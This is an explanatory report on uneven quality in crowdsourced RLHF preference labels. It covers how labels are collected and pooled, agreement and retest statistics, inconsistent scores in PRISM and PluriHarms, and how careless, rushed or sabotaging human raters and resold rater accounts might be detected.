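# Evidence of uneven rater quality in crowdsourced RLHF preference data

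## How preference labels are collected and what can be wrong with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chat models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The chat model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Developers adopted the method because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

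Researchers call the people who compare answers annotators, labellers, evaluators or crowdworkers; "rater" here covers them all. Each preference label records which answer a rater judged better and sometimes by how much. Raters differ in how carefully they read, what they know, whether they do the work themselves and how easily a confident tone sways them. To decide whether to trust a preference dataset, readers need to know how large these differences are and how they show up.

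### One label, from prompt to row

Suppose the prompt is a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The developer's current model writes two answers. Answer A gives three or four days if the rice was refrigerated soon after cooking, and includes some doubt about rice that sat out for the afternoon. Answer B gives two weeks in a sealed container and adds that there is no risk. A rater opens the task on a website and picks one answer, possibly without reading both.

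Raters record their preferences in different ways. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset from NVIDIA, they chose among seven scored options and wrote a justification. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes has no option for a tie. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce the rankings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer before training, because such data are easy to optimise. The reward model then receives only the prompt and the two labelled answers, with no record of how long the rater spent or whether the choice was close. Both answers may also be wrong, since "chosen" means only that the rater preferred one to the other.

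The developer builds the model, writes the instructions and pays a vendor, which recruits and manages the raters and sells their labels. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with a batch of labels delivered each week and the developer expected to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers are in a hurry because they want labels on answers from the model they are training now, and labels on an older model's answers lose value. Vendors are short of supply, and some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

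The third party is the rater. Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation place skilled raters with the large laboratories, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Applicants sit a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their speech patterns as well as their technical answers, and Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. One rater, who spoke anonymously, said that the client cut the time allowed for each task, that work which ran over the limit went unpaid, and that the project's workforce tripled. Her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. This is one person's account, and Bianet also describes raters who thrive, but a rater who isn't paid for slow answers has a reason to skim or to ask a chatbot.

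Most pairs get only one label or a few, mainly because of cost. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At ten dollars a label, $500,000 would cover 50,000 pairs labelled once or 10,000 pairs labelled five times. Developers have tended to prefer the greater variety. Anthropic's team wrote in 2022 that it hoped diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Repeat judgements from the same person are just as scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites the public voting site now called Arena, where 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, fewer than three each on average. Developers now also use many judgements from language models, which cost under a cent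 each, but outsiders don't know the mix of human and model labels behind the latest models.

### From many raters to one score

The usual way to turn rows into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out hidden strengths from paired contests. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

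A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training processes one row or a batch of rows at a time. It scores both answers in each row, computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. The penalty is small if the chosen answer already scores higher and large if it scores lower. For example, if answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the penalty is 0.13 for a label favoring A and 2.13 for a label favoring B, and the label favoring B pushes the scores about seven times as strongly. A row that contradicts the current scores therefore has a stronger effect on them than one that agrees, regardless of why the rater chose that answer.

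The formula has no term for the rater. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, notes that the standard procedure drops the rater's identity when it pools the labels, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the underlying assumption that all raters are identical and equally noisy. The fit therefore treats the labels as if one person had produced them all, choosing consistently on easy pairs and less consistently on close ones.

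Very different groups of raters can produce the same fitted gap. Suppose 73 of 100 labels on one pair favour A, which gives a gap of 1. Those labels might come from 100 people who would each choose A about 73% of the time. They might come from 73 people who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B. Or they could come from 46 careful readers who all chose A and 54 people who clicked without reading and split evenly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that if raters are of different types, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the types, and only rankings of three or more answers can.

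None of this makes the formula useless. Lambert calls it an approximation that often works well, and for pairs where one answer is plainly better the identity of the rater hardly matters. The trouble starts where raters part ways. Aiyer and Shao show that the pooled result can then rank answers in the wrong order even by the standard of average satisfaction. Let seven raters in ten prefer A by a margin of 1, and let the other three prefer B by a margin of 4. On average B is ahead by half a point. But A wins about 52% of the comparisons, so the fitted scores put A first. (Whether one person's 4 and another's 1 belong on the same scale is an old dispute, and the example assumes that they do.)

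Researchers can partly measure how far real raters depart from the single imaginary one. Raj used PRISM, an open dataset with a stable identifier for each rater, to study the scores from 0 to 100 given by 1,394 people. Some used a narrower range of the scale, some used a wider one, and some gave higher scores overall. Compared with a single fit for everyone, fitting each person's use of the scale separately cut the error in predicting their scores by 7.02%, and moving each separate fit partway towards the average cut it by 8.58%. The share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly did not change, as expected, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't reorder the answers. This difference between raters is therefore fairly harmless to labels that only record which answer is better. Other differences are more harmful, and some variants of the formula, such as the one in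 *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), add a reliability term for each rater. These variants require a record of who gave each label, which many datasets lack.

### Error and honest difference

In the rice example, one rater picks answer B, the wrong one, because she has stopped reading and clicks whichever button is nearer the cursor. This error is random because it favours no particular kind of answer. With enough labels, it mostly blurs the differences between scores without biasing them.

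When a rater consistently picks the answer that sounds more confident, and others do the same, the error is systematic. Collecting more labels from similar raters does not reduce it, and a reward model will learn it as readily as any other pattern in the labels.

In the remaining case, raters disagree even though each reports their preference accurately. Suppose instead that both answers are correct, but one is a single sentence and the other is a paragraph on the bacteria involved. One rater prefers the sentence and another prefers the paragraph because their tastes differ. On other prompts, raters might differ in values, such as whether they find a joke about religion acceptable.

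Each of these cases appears in the data as a row where the chosen answer is not the one most people would have chosen. Only the first two are faults, because in those cases the label does not record what it is meant to. Removing the label from the rater who likes paragraphs would make the dataset reflect what people want less accurately.

A rater who picks the more confident of two answers about eating two-week-old rice may have made a mistake, or he may simply prefer confident answers. The test is whether he would stand by his choice after learning that the rice could make him ill. If he wouldn't, he wanted correct advice and the confident wording misled him. The test is hard to apply to a choice between two poems, and much real preference data is more like that choice than the one about rice.

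Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly distinguish noise from signal, depending on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on the rater's own experience and beliefs, so disagreement is part of the finding. They add that raters can be careless on subjective tasks too, so developers can't treat all disagreement as diversity. Writing stricter rules until everyone agrees doesn't solve the problem either. They retell the case of researchers who defined television violence so tightly that their raters agreed very well, but the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

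Labels can be flawed even when raters are careful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research on surveys and choice, which finds that people regularly answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in front of them. A conscientious rater with no preference still has to choose an answer, and the resulting label is as uninformative as a careless one. Raters may also interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Their labels would then disagree because the question is ambiguous, not because anyone rated badly.

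The other complication is that developers want raters for different purposes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles, in which raters extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to judge, supply evidence about some fact or about community opinion, or decide matters with authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fits the first role. The OpenAI team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. In the same year, Anthropic's team mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

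A developer that wants labels to match its own standard may well count an honest difference of taste as an error, and by that standard it would be right. It should still treat a rater who disagrees after reading the answers differently from one who clicks without reading them, because clearer instructions can help only the first.

Showing a rater the same pair twice helps distinguish random clicks from real preferences, because a random choice will often change while a preference usually holds. A systematic error also usually holds, so distinguishing it from a preference requires an item with a known right answer. Neither check is available when the data has one label per pair and no repeats. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes it as difficult to tell whether a given disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or poor work. The study recorded raters' mouse movements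 as they read, since the choice alone does not reveal the cause.

### Four faults, and how much outsiders can see

Four faults account for most of the worry about raters.

- Low effort: the rater clicks at random, rushes or, now and then, spoils the labels on purpose.
- Undisclosed use of language models: the rater passes the task to a chatbot and submits its verdict as their own.
- Favour for confident wrong answers: the rater reads honestly but takes an assured tone as a sign of truth.
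- Missing expertise: the prompt concerns code, medicine or mathematics that the rater cannot check.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while labels from language models have low noise and high bias. If this were always true, collecting more labels would fix most problems with human data. The rule describes low-effort rating fairly well, but other problems can bias labels in a consistent direction. Raters who rely on a chatbot pass on its biases, some raters favour answers that sound confident, and raters who can't follow a proof may judge it by its length or layout. Lambert also lists human biases towards flattery, long answers and certain formatting, so the rule is best read as a comparison with machine labels.

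Almost nobody outside the developers can check how common these faults are in the data behind today's leading models, because the datasets are proprietary. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The evidence comes from four other sources, each with its own limitations. Open datasets can be inspected row by row, but their makers have often cleaned them first. The 7,118 pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, exclude those where the raters' scores nearly cancelled out, such as −1, −1 and 1, and problems would be easiest to see in those pairs. On crowd platforms used for research, experimenters can plant known errors and count how many raters are fooled, though the pay and screening there may differ a good deal from a vendor's. Developers' own papers describe real pipelines, but they include only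 what the developers chose to report, and two of the most informative date from 2022. Leaked documents and raters' accounts come closest to current commercial practice. They can establish that something happened on a particular project, but they give almost no basis for estimating how often it happens.

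## Measuring whether raters agree with one another and with themselves

The cheapest check on a preference dataset is to send some of the response pairs to two raters and count how often they prefer the same response. This requires no expert or answer key, and papers on preference data often report some version of it. But the result is easy to misread, because the agreement rate depends on the raters' tastes, the difficulty of the pairs and chance, as well as on how careful the raters are.

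### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two people who never read a word would still match on about half of all two-way choices, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect from two raters who use each label as often as these two do but ignore the item in front of them. Suppose two raters match on 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By luck they would both pick left on 25 pairs and both pick right on another 25, so p_e is 0.5 and

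κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

The raters' kappa is 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse. Researchers often call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", but that label is only a convention. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with rating scales and missing labels.

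Kappa can also mislead when raters use one label almost all the time. Two raters checked the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person. On one question they gave the same verdict 97.75% of the time. But both chose the same category for nearly every item, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. The raters plainly agreed about the ordinary cases, but there were too few exceptions to establish whether they agreed about those too. The same problem affects safety flags, which raters use rarely, but it mostly does not affect preference pairs as long as the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left.

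### Published rates, 2019 to 2026

The earliest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters chose among four texts, so chance agreement is 25%, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The researchers agreed with the raters they had hired through Scale AI, a vendor, on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries, and with one another about 60% of the time. If everyone used the four positions equally, the researchers' agreement with one another gives a kappa of 0.47, equivalent to 73% agreement when choosing between two texts. Their agreement with the hired raters gives only 0.17 for sentiment and 0.28 for summaries.

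OpenAI then supervised its raters much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It paid them by the hour, trained them on a shared set of summaries, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest. On two-way choices, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and with one another 72% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The 77% partly reflects how OpenAI selected the raters, since agreement with its researchers was one of the criteria.

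The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This level of agreement evidently did not depend on the screening test, though one group may have judged harder pairs than the other.

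Anthropic screened its raters lightly, by spot-checking their writing, and found lower agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers, which it describes as poor. On evenly split pairs, that is a kappa of 0.26. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so each had a large influence on it.

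More recent figures fall in the same range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts per pair. Two experts on the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.43), with more agreement on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35). Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per item and "no preference" as a third option. The students agreed on 59% of items (weighted kappa 0.40). *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 preference pairs. Agreement was at the low end in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot answers, with about five workers per answer. Comparing each worker with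 the average of the others gave an alpha of 0.32. The researchers suspected that workers lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time.

These numbers can't be used to rank groups of raters, because they depend on more than how careful the raters are. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement ran from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed their cases reached about 95%. Agreement also depends on whether raters can call a tie. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house raters with an outside group on 209 pairs and found 70% agreement, but the two groups picked opposite answers on just 4.5%. In the remaining quarter of cases, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie. Without a tie option, the raters who called a tie would have had to choose,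 and some would have picked the opposite answer from the other group.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference apparently came from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

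Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers curated to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. When a vendor advertises 85% agreement, the figure may come from careful raters, from easy pairs and a uniform workforce, or from raters who all consult the same chatbot.

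### What 73% agreement can hide

Take pairs that each have a right answer, and suppose raters make their mistakes independently. If every rater is right with probability p, two of them match when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.73 gives p = 0.84. So a pool in which everyone is 84% accurate would produce the familiar figure.

A pool in which 68% of raters never err and 32% click at random would also produce 73% agreement. In 46% of random pairs from this pool, both raters are careful and always agree. In the other 54%, at least one rater is clicking at random, so the two agree half the time, which adds 27 percentage points.

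The two pools have the same average agreement because both have an average accuracy of 84% (in the mixed pool, the 68% plus half of the 32%), and when mistakes are independent, average agreement depends only on average accuracy. On matters of taste, 73% agreement can arise without any mistakes, if 84% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other. A buyer should respond differently to these cases, collecting more labels per pair if the raters are uniformly fallible and removing the 32% who are right only half the time if the pool is mixed. If raters differ only in taste, none of them has done anything wrong.

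To tell the two pools apart, the buyer needs results for each rater. In the uniform pool, everybody matches the others about 73% of the time. In the mixed pool, a careful rater matches a randomly chosen colleague 84% of the time, while a clicker does so 50% of the time. If each rater shares 100 pairs with others, chance shifts an individual score by only four or five points, so the clickers stand out. With ten shared pairs, it shifts the score by about 14 points and the groups overlap. OpenAI's summarisation team could make this comparison because 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset should allow it too, since at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 sets of answers.

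A careful rater can still get a low agreement score. Someone with steady minority tastes will match colleagues less often, and might well fall below 50%. A score that low would be reassuring about effort, because random clicking produces about 50% agreement, and only someone who reads the answers (or has misunderstood which one to pick) can disagree more often than chance.

A buyer can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much extra labels improve accuracy. If raters and researchers are each right 83% of the time and make mistakes independently, a single rater agrees with a researcher on 72% of pairs, and the majority of three raters agrees on 78%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a rise close to this, from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve OpenAI's reward model, but this is weak evidence about a pool with many clickers, because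 OpenAI had already let its worst raters go.

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with one another, so agreement between raters does not cap a model's performance, though it is often read that way. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. But if the experts are about 83% accurate and err independently, a perfect model would match 83% of their individual labels, because only the expert in each comparison would make mistakes. A similar pattern appeared in *HumanAgencyBench*, where the language model o3 agreed with the average human score far better (alpha 0.58) than the typical human did with the average of the other humans.

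All of this assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If every rater prefers the same confident but wrong answer, every label for that pair is wrong but agreement is perfect, so no agreement statistic, per rater or otherwise, can reveal the mistake.

### Asking the same rater twice

Showing a rater the same comparison again exposes random clicking and helps separate inconsistency within raters from differences between them. Suppose raters agree with themselves 85% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. The 15% self-disagreement is inconsistency within each rater. The further 12 points of disagreement come from lasting differences between raters, either in taste or in the errors they consistently make.

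Retests of real preference choices are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal details and the other without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The other 32% were not all reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. Agreement with the original choice was 73.9% when that choice was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better".

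With only ten people and 75 pairs, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. The researchers still considered it important enough to test their model on the strong preferences only. Anthropic had likewise dropped its raters' weakest preferences in 2022. OpenAI's summarisation team found that its low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth including.

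Self-agreement of 68% is a poor result only if the pairs were easy. A rater who picks the response she prefers 80% of the time on any given occasion will repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and this is how a rater behaves under the Bradley-Terry model when the two responses are fairly close.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured self-agreement across question formats by having students judge the same items twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), while direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). Changing the question format therefore changed the labels nearly as much as changing the rater. The items that caused problems also differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude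 that scores and choices may measure somewhat different things.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two texts were and gave stable verdicts when the same pair came back later in reverse order. Yet they agreed with one another only modestly on overall similarity (alpha 0.37). Each rater seems to have applied a personal standard consistently. Judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference, so the result may not carry over. Reversing the order would still be useful in preference studies, because without it a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent.

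Some researchers want to monitor raters by showing them the same pair twice instead of checking their choices against an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for doing so. When two responses are close in quality, careful raters disagree, so a mismatch with the expert reveals little about a rater's diligence, but a mismatch with her own earlier choice still reveals something. This advantage depends on diligent raters repeating their choices. The paper treats that as a natural assumption, but a retest rate of 68% makes it less plausible.

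Researchers can also check a rater's self-consistency without repeating comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting violations of this rule. A rater who chooses at random will violate it on a quarter of all triples, on average. The method requires three or more answers to the same prompt, with the same person judging all the pairs. It also gives misleading results when a rater changes criteria, for example by judging one pair on grammar and the next on fluency.

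### Contradictory scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

To test whether labels reflect preferences at all, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two open datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. One was PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot answers. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two items were, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

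Some raters gave very different scores to identical or reworded text. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored this exchange at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same accurate answer about geocaching at 89 and then at 15. In PluriHarms, one person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

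These cases are striking, but the percentages are less reliable than they look. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 involved identical answers, and only 44 had the same prompt, answer and model. In the rest, the rater may have had a reason to give different scores. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A check in the paper's appendix found that 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs selected with the same similarity cut-off were inconsistent. Those pairs probably include many different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater should score differently.

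The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them, one prompt is more harmful than the other. For instance, a request for several kinds of personal detail about pupils is worse than a request about grades alone. On those four pairs, about 106 of the 392 pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers thought correct, yet these are included in the headline total of 240 inconsistencies. The three pairs with equivalent prompts are a better measure of inconsistency. On those, 29% of raters' score pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

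Those three pairs also contain both kinds of error. On two versions of a question about finding software weaknesses, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the average barely changed, so the changes cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, a systematic shift.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that when they split the PluriHarms raters at the median, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Here they measured consistency within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than by whether scores changed on a repeated item. They divided the spread of a person's scores in the theme by the spread they would expect from a random selection of that person's scores. A rater who distinguishes a mild request about self-harm from a grave one will have a wide spread, and so count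 as less consistent than one who scores every such request at 95. Li and colleagues built the prompts to cover the whole range from harmless to harmful, so a wide spread may often reflect good judgement. Permissive raters would then look inconsistent partly because of how the measure works.

In a simulation, keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, although the most widely repeated claim is that removing inconsistent raters changes it on 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50, and compared the results with those from drawing on all raters. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts. The published figure may add the two counts, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The filter also discards half of the raters,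 not just a few bad ones, and the verdicts were unusually easy to flip because PluriHarms aimed to take 64% of its prompts from the three middle levels of harm.

Two further gaps limit what these results imply for RLHF. First, both analyses use only ratings, while reward models usually learn from choices. A person can change an answer's score from 87 to 54 and still prefer it to the alternative. Raters also use scales differently, as Raj's work on PRISM showed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual raters judging aesthetic quality placed between 10% and 81% of their scores at the ends of a five-point scale, and they agreed somewhat better when they compared items directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for comparisons of chatbot answers, so ratings aren't necessarily worse. Second, nobody trained a reward model on the filtered data, and Ghafouri and colleagues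 leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Inattention, no opinion or ordinary noise

Inattention is the obvious explanation when someone gives a greeting 10 and later 100, and it fits some cases well. When a model simply repeated a person's message back to them, one rater scored the reply 91 once and 50 another time, and it is hard to believe that anyone who had read it would choose 91. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But a rater who was reading when she passed a check may not have been reading an hour later.

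The researchers' explanation is that people often have no preference to report. They sorted the 44 exact repeats by hand and put 25 in this class. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the rater had made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into the "no preference" class. The researchers treat this as support for the scheme, but one of the coders' criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so the result was close to guaranteed. The 44 cases also exclude exact repeats that drew similar scores, so they can't be used to estimate how often people with no opinion answer anyway.

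A third group would call most of this ordinary variation. Someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for each rater and item can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people who are truly undecided. They object that a noise term can't distinguish a label with no information from one that depends on the wording, and that errors in a consistent direction won't average out. The reactor prompts are decent evidence for the second point. The 13-point gap is weaker evidence, for the reason given above.

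The data so far do not show which explanation is right, but each implies a different pattern of changed answers. If raters are inattentive, the changes should cluster in certain raters and appear on easy and hard pairs alike. If raters lack opinions, the changes should cluster in certain items, and many should disappear once raters may answer "no preference". Ordinary noise should produce many changes on close pairs and few on clear ones. The existing evidence leans against blaming a handful of bad raters. Inconsistency scores in PluriHarms vary continuously, with no separate group at the bad end, and differences between themes account for over four times as much of the variation as lasting differences between raters. Both findings rest on the questionable spread measure.

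Personal traits did not predict which raters would be inconsistent. The researchers tested age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of abuse online and several psychological scales on 97 PluriHarms raters, and none reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Traits also explained almost none of the inconsistency in PRISM. Small effects could still exist, and the listed traits do not include how long raters spent or how tired they were. Still, these results give vendors no support for using background questionnaires to find consistent raters. Li and colleagues did find that traits explained a little of the variation in the harm ratings themselves, about 2%.

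Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repetition rate adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats measure a rater's consistency only roughly, because chance alone can shift the score by about ten percentage points. They are usually enough to identify a rater who chooses at random when the others repeat their answers 90% of the time, but they can't reliably distinguish a rater whose true consistency is 70% from one whose true consistency is 80%.

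## Detecting raters who click at random, rush or sabotage

Raters who click at random should be easy to catch, because they fail questions with obvious answers and often contradict themselves when shown the same pair again. Other raters always choose the left-hand answer or skim because they are under time pressure. A few deliberately pick the worse answer, and sometimes the person doing the rating isn't the one the vendor hired. These behaviors produce different patterns in the data, so a check that catches one can completely miss another.

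### The trace each habit leaves

Suppose every pair has a clearly better answer and the developer shuffles which one appears on the left. Suppose also that a typical rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, a careful rater picks it 97% of the time, and raters make mistakes independently. The table shows what the developer would see.

| Rater | Picks the left-hand answer | Picks the better answer | Picks the same answer when the pair returns in reverse order | Matches a colleague |
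|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 50% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| Reads 70% of pairs, clicks at random on the rest | 50% | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks left | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks the worse answer on purpose | 50% | 3% | 94% | 18% |

The rater who always clicks left is the easiest to detect, because nobody who reads shuffled pairs chooses the left-hand answer 100 times out of 100. The rater who always sabotages is nearly as easy, because he agrees with colleagues far less often than a random guesser would. The rater who clicks at random only part of the time is hard to detect, because labels alone can't distinguish him from an honest rater who makes mistakes. An honest rater who reads everything and is right 84% of the time would agree with colleagues, and repeat her own choices, about 73% of the time, which is almost the same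 as the part-time clicker's rates.

Raters who rush tend to click at random only some of the time. Not being paid for the extra time a task takes, as one contractor described to Bianet, encourages skimming, although her account doesn't establish that anyone's labels got worse. A rushed rater may also glance at both answers and pick the longer or tidier one. This can do more harm than guessing because her mistakes all favor the same kind of answer, and she will look more consistent than a random clicker.

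Direct evidence of sabotage is thin. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, interviewed an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. The contractor described either choosing at random without paying attention or deliberately picking the worst output. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* includes more of the quotation, in which the contractor doubts that this makes much difference because hundreds of other people also rate answers. This is only partly right. Most pairs get one label or a few, so the other raters are mostly working on different pairs, and their labels can dilute a bad label's effect on the reward model but can't outvote it.

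One confession shows that sabotage happens, but not how often. A moderately clever saboteur could also avoid detection. In the example above, someone who deliberately picked the worse answer on one pair in five and read the rest properly would agree with colleagues 69% of the time, only four percentage points less than an honest rater of average accuracy. Anyone who reads closely enough to find the worse answer can also recognise an attention check and pass it.

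### Accounts that someone else uses

A vendor's entrance test is informative only if the person who passed it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on rater platforms, mainly Outlier, which is owned by the vendor Scale AI. Outlier bases pay on a rater's country of residence, so a Spanish or Canadian account earns more than a Kenyan one for the same tasks. Opening an account requires a local phone number, an identity document and tax details. A broker obtains these from a resident and connects through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. Some brokers sell the finished account, while some account holders keep theirs and split the pay with whoever does the tasks.

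To test this market, the reporters posed as a Spaniard in a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. There they met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name and claimed to set up ten a day. They also tried to buy an account, but after they had paid $70 and then another $30, the seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. They then advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, and talked to six Kenyans. One showed them a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before in return for half the pay. Another said that he managed a team and that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts.

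These are mostly claims made to prospective customers and partners, at least one of them by a swindler. Although they are good evidence that a market exists, they are poor evidence of how many labels pass through it. A wider search by Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not answer directly when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks.

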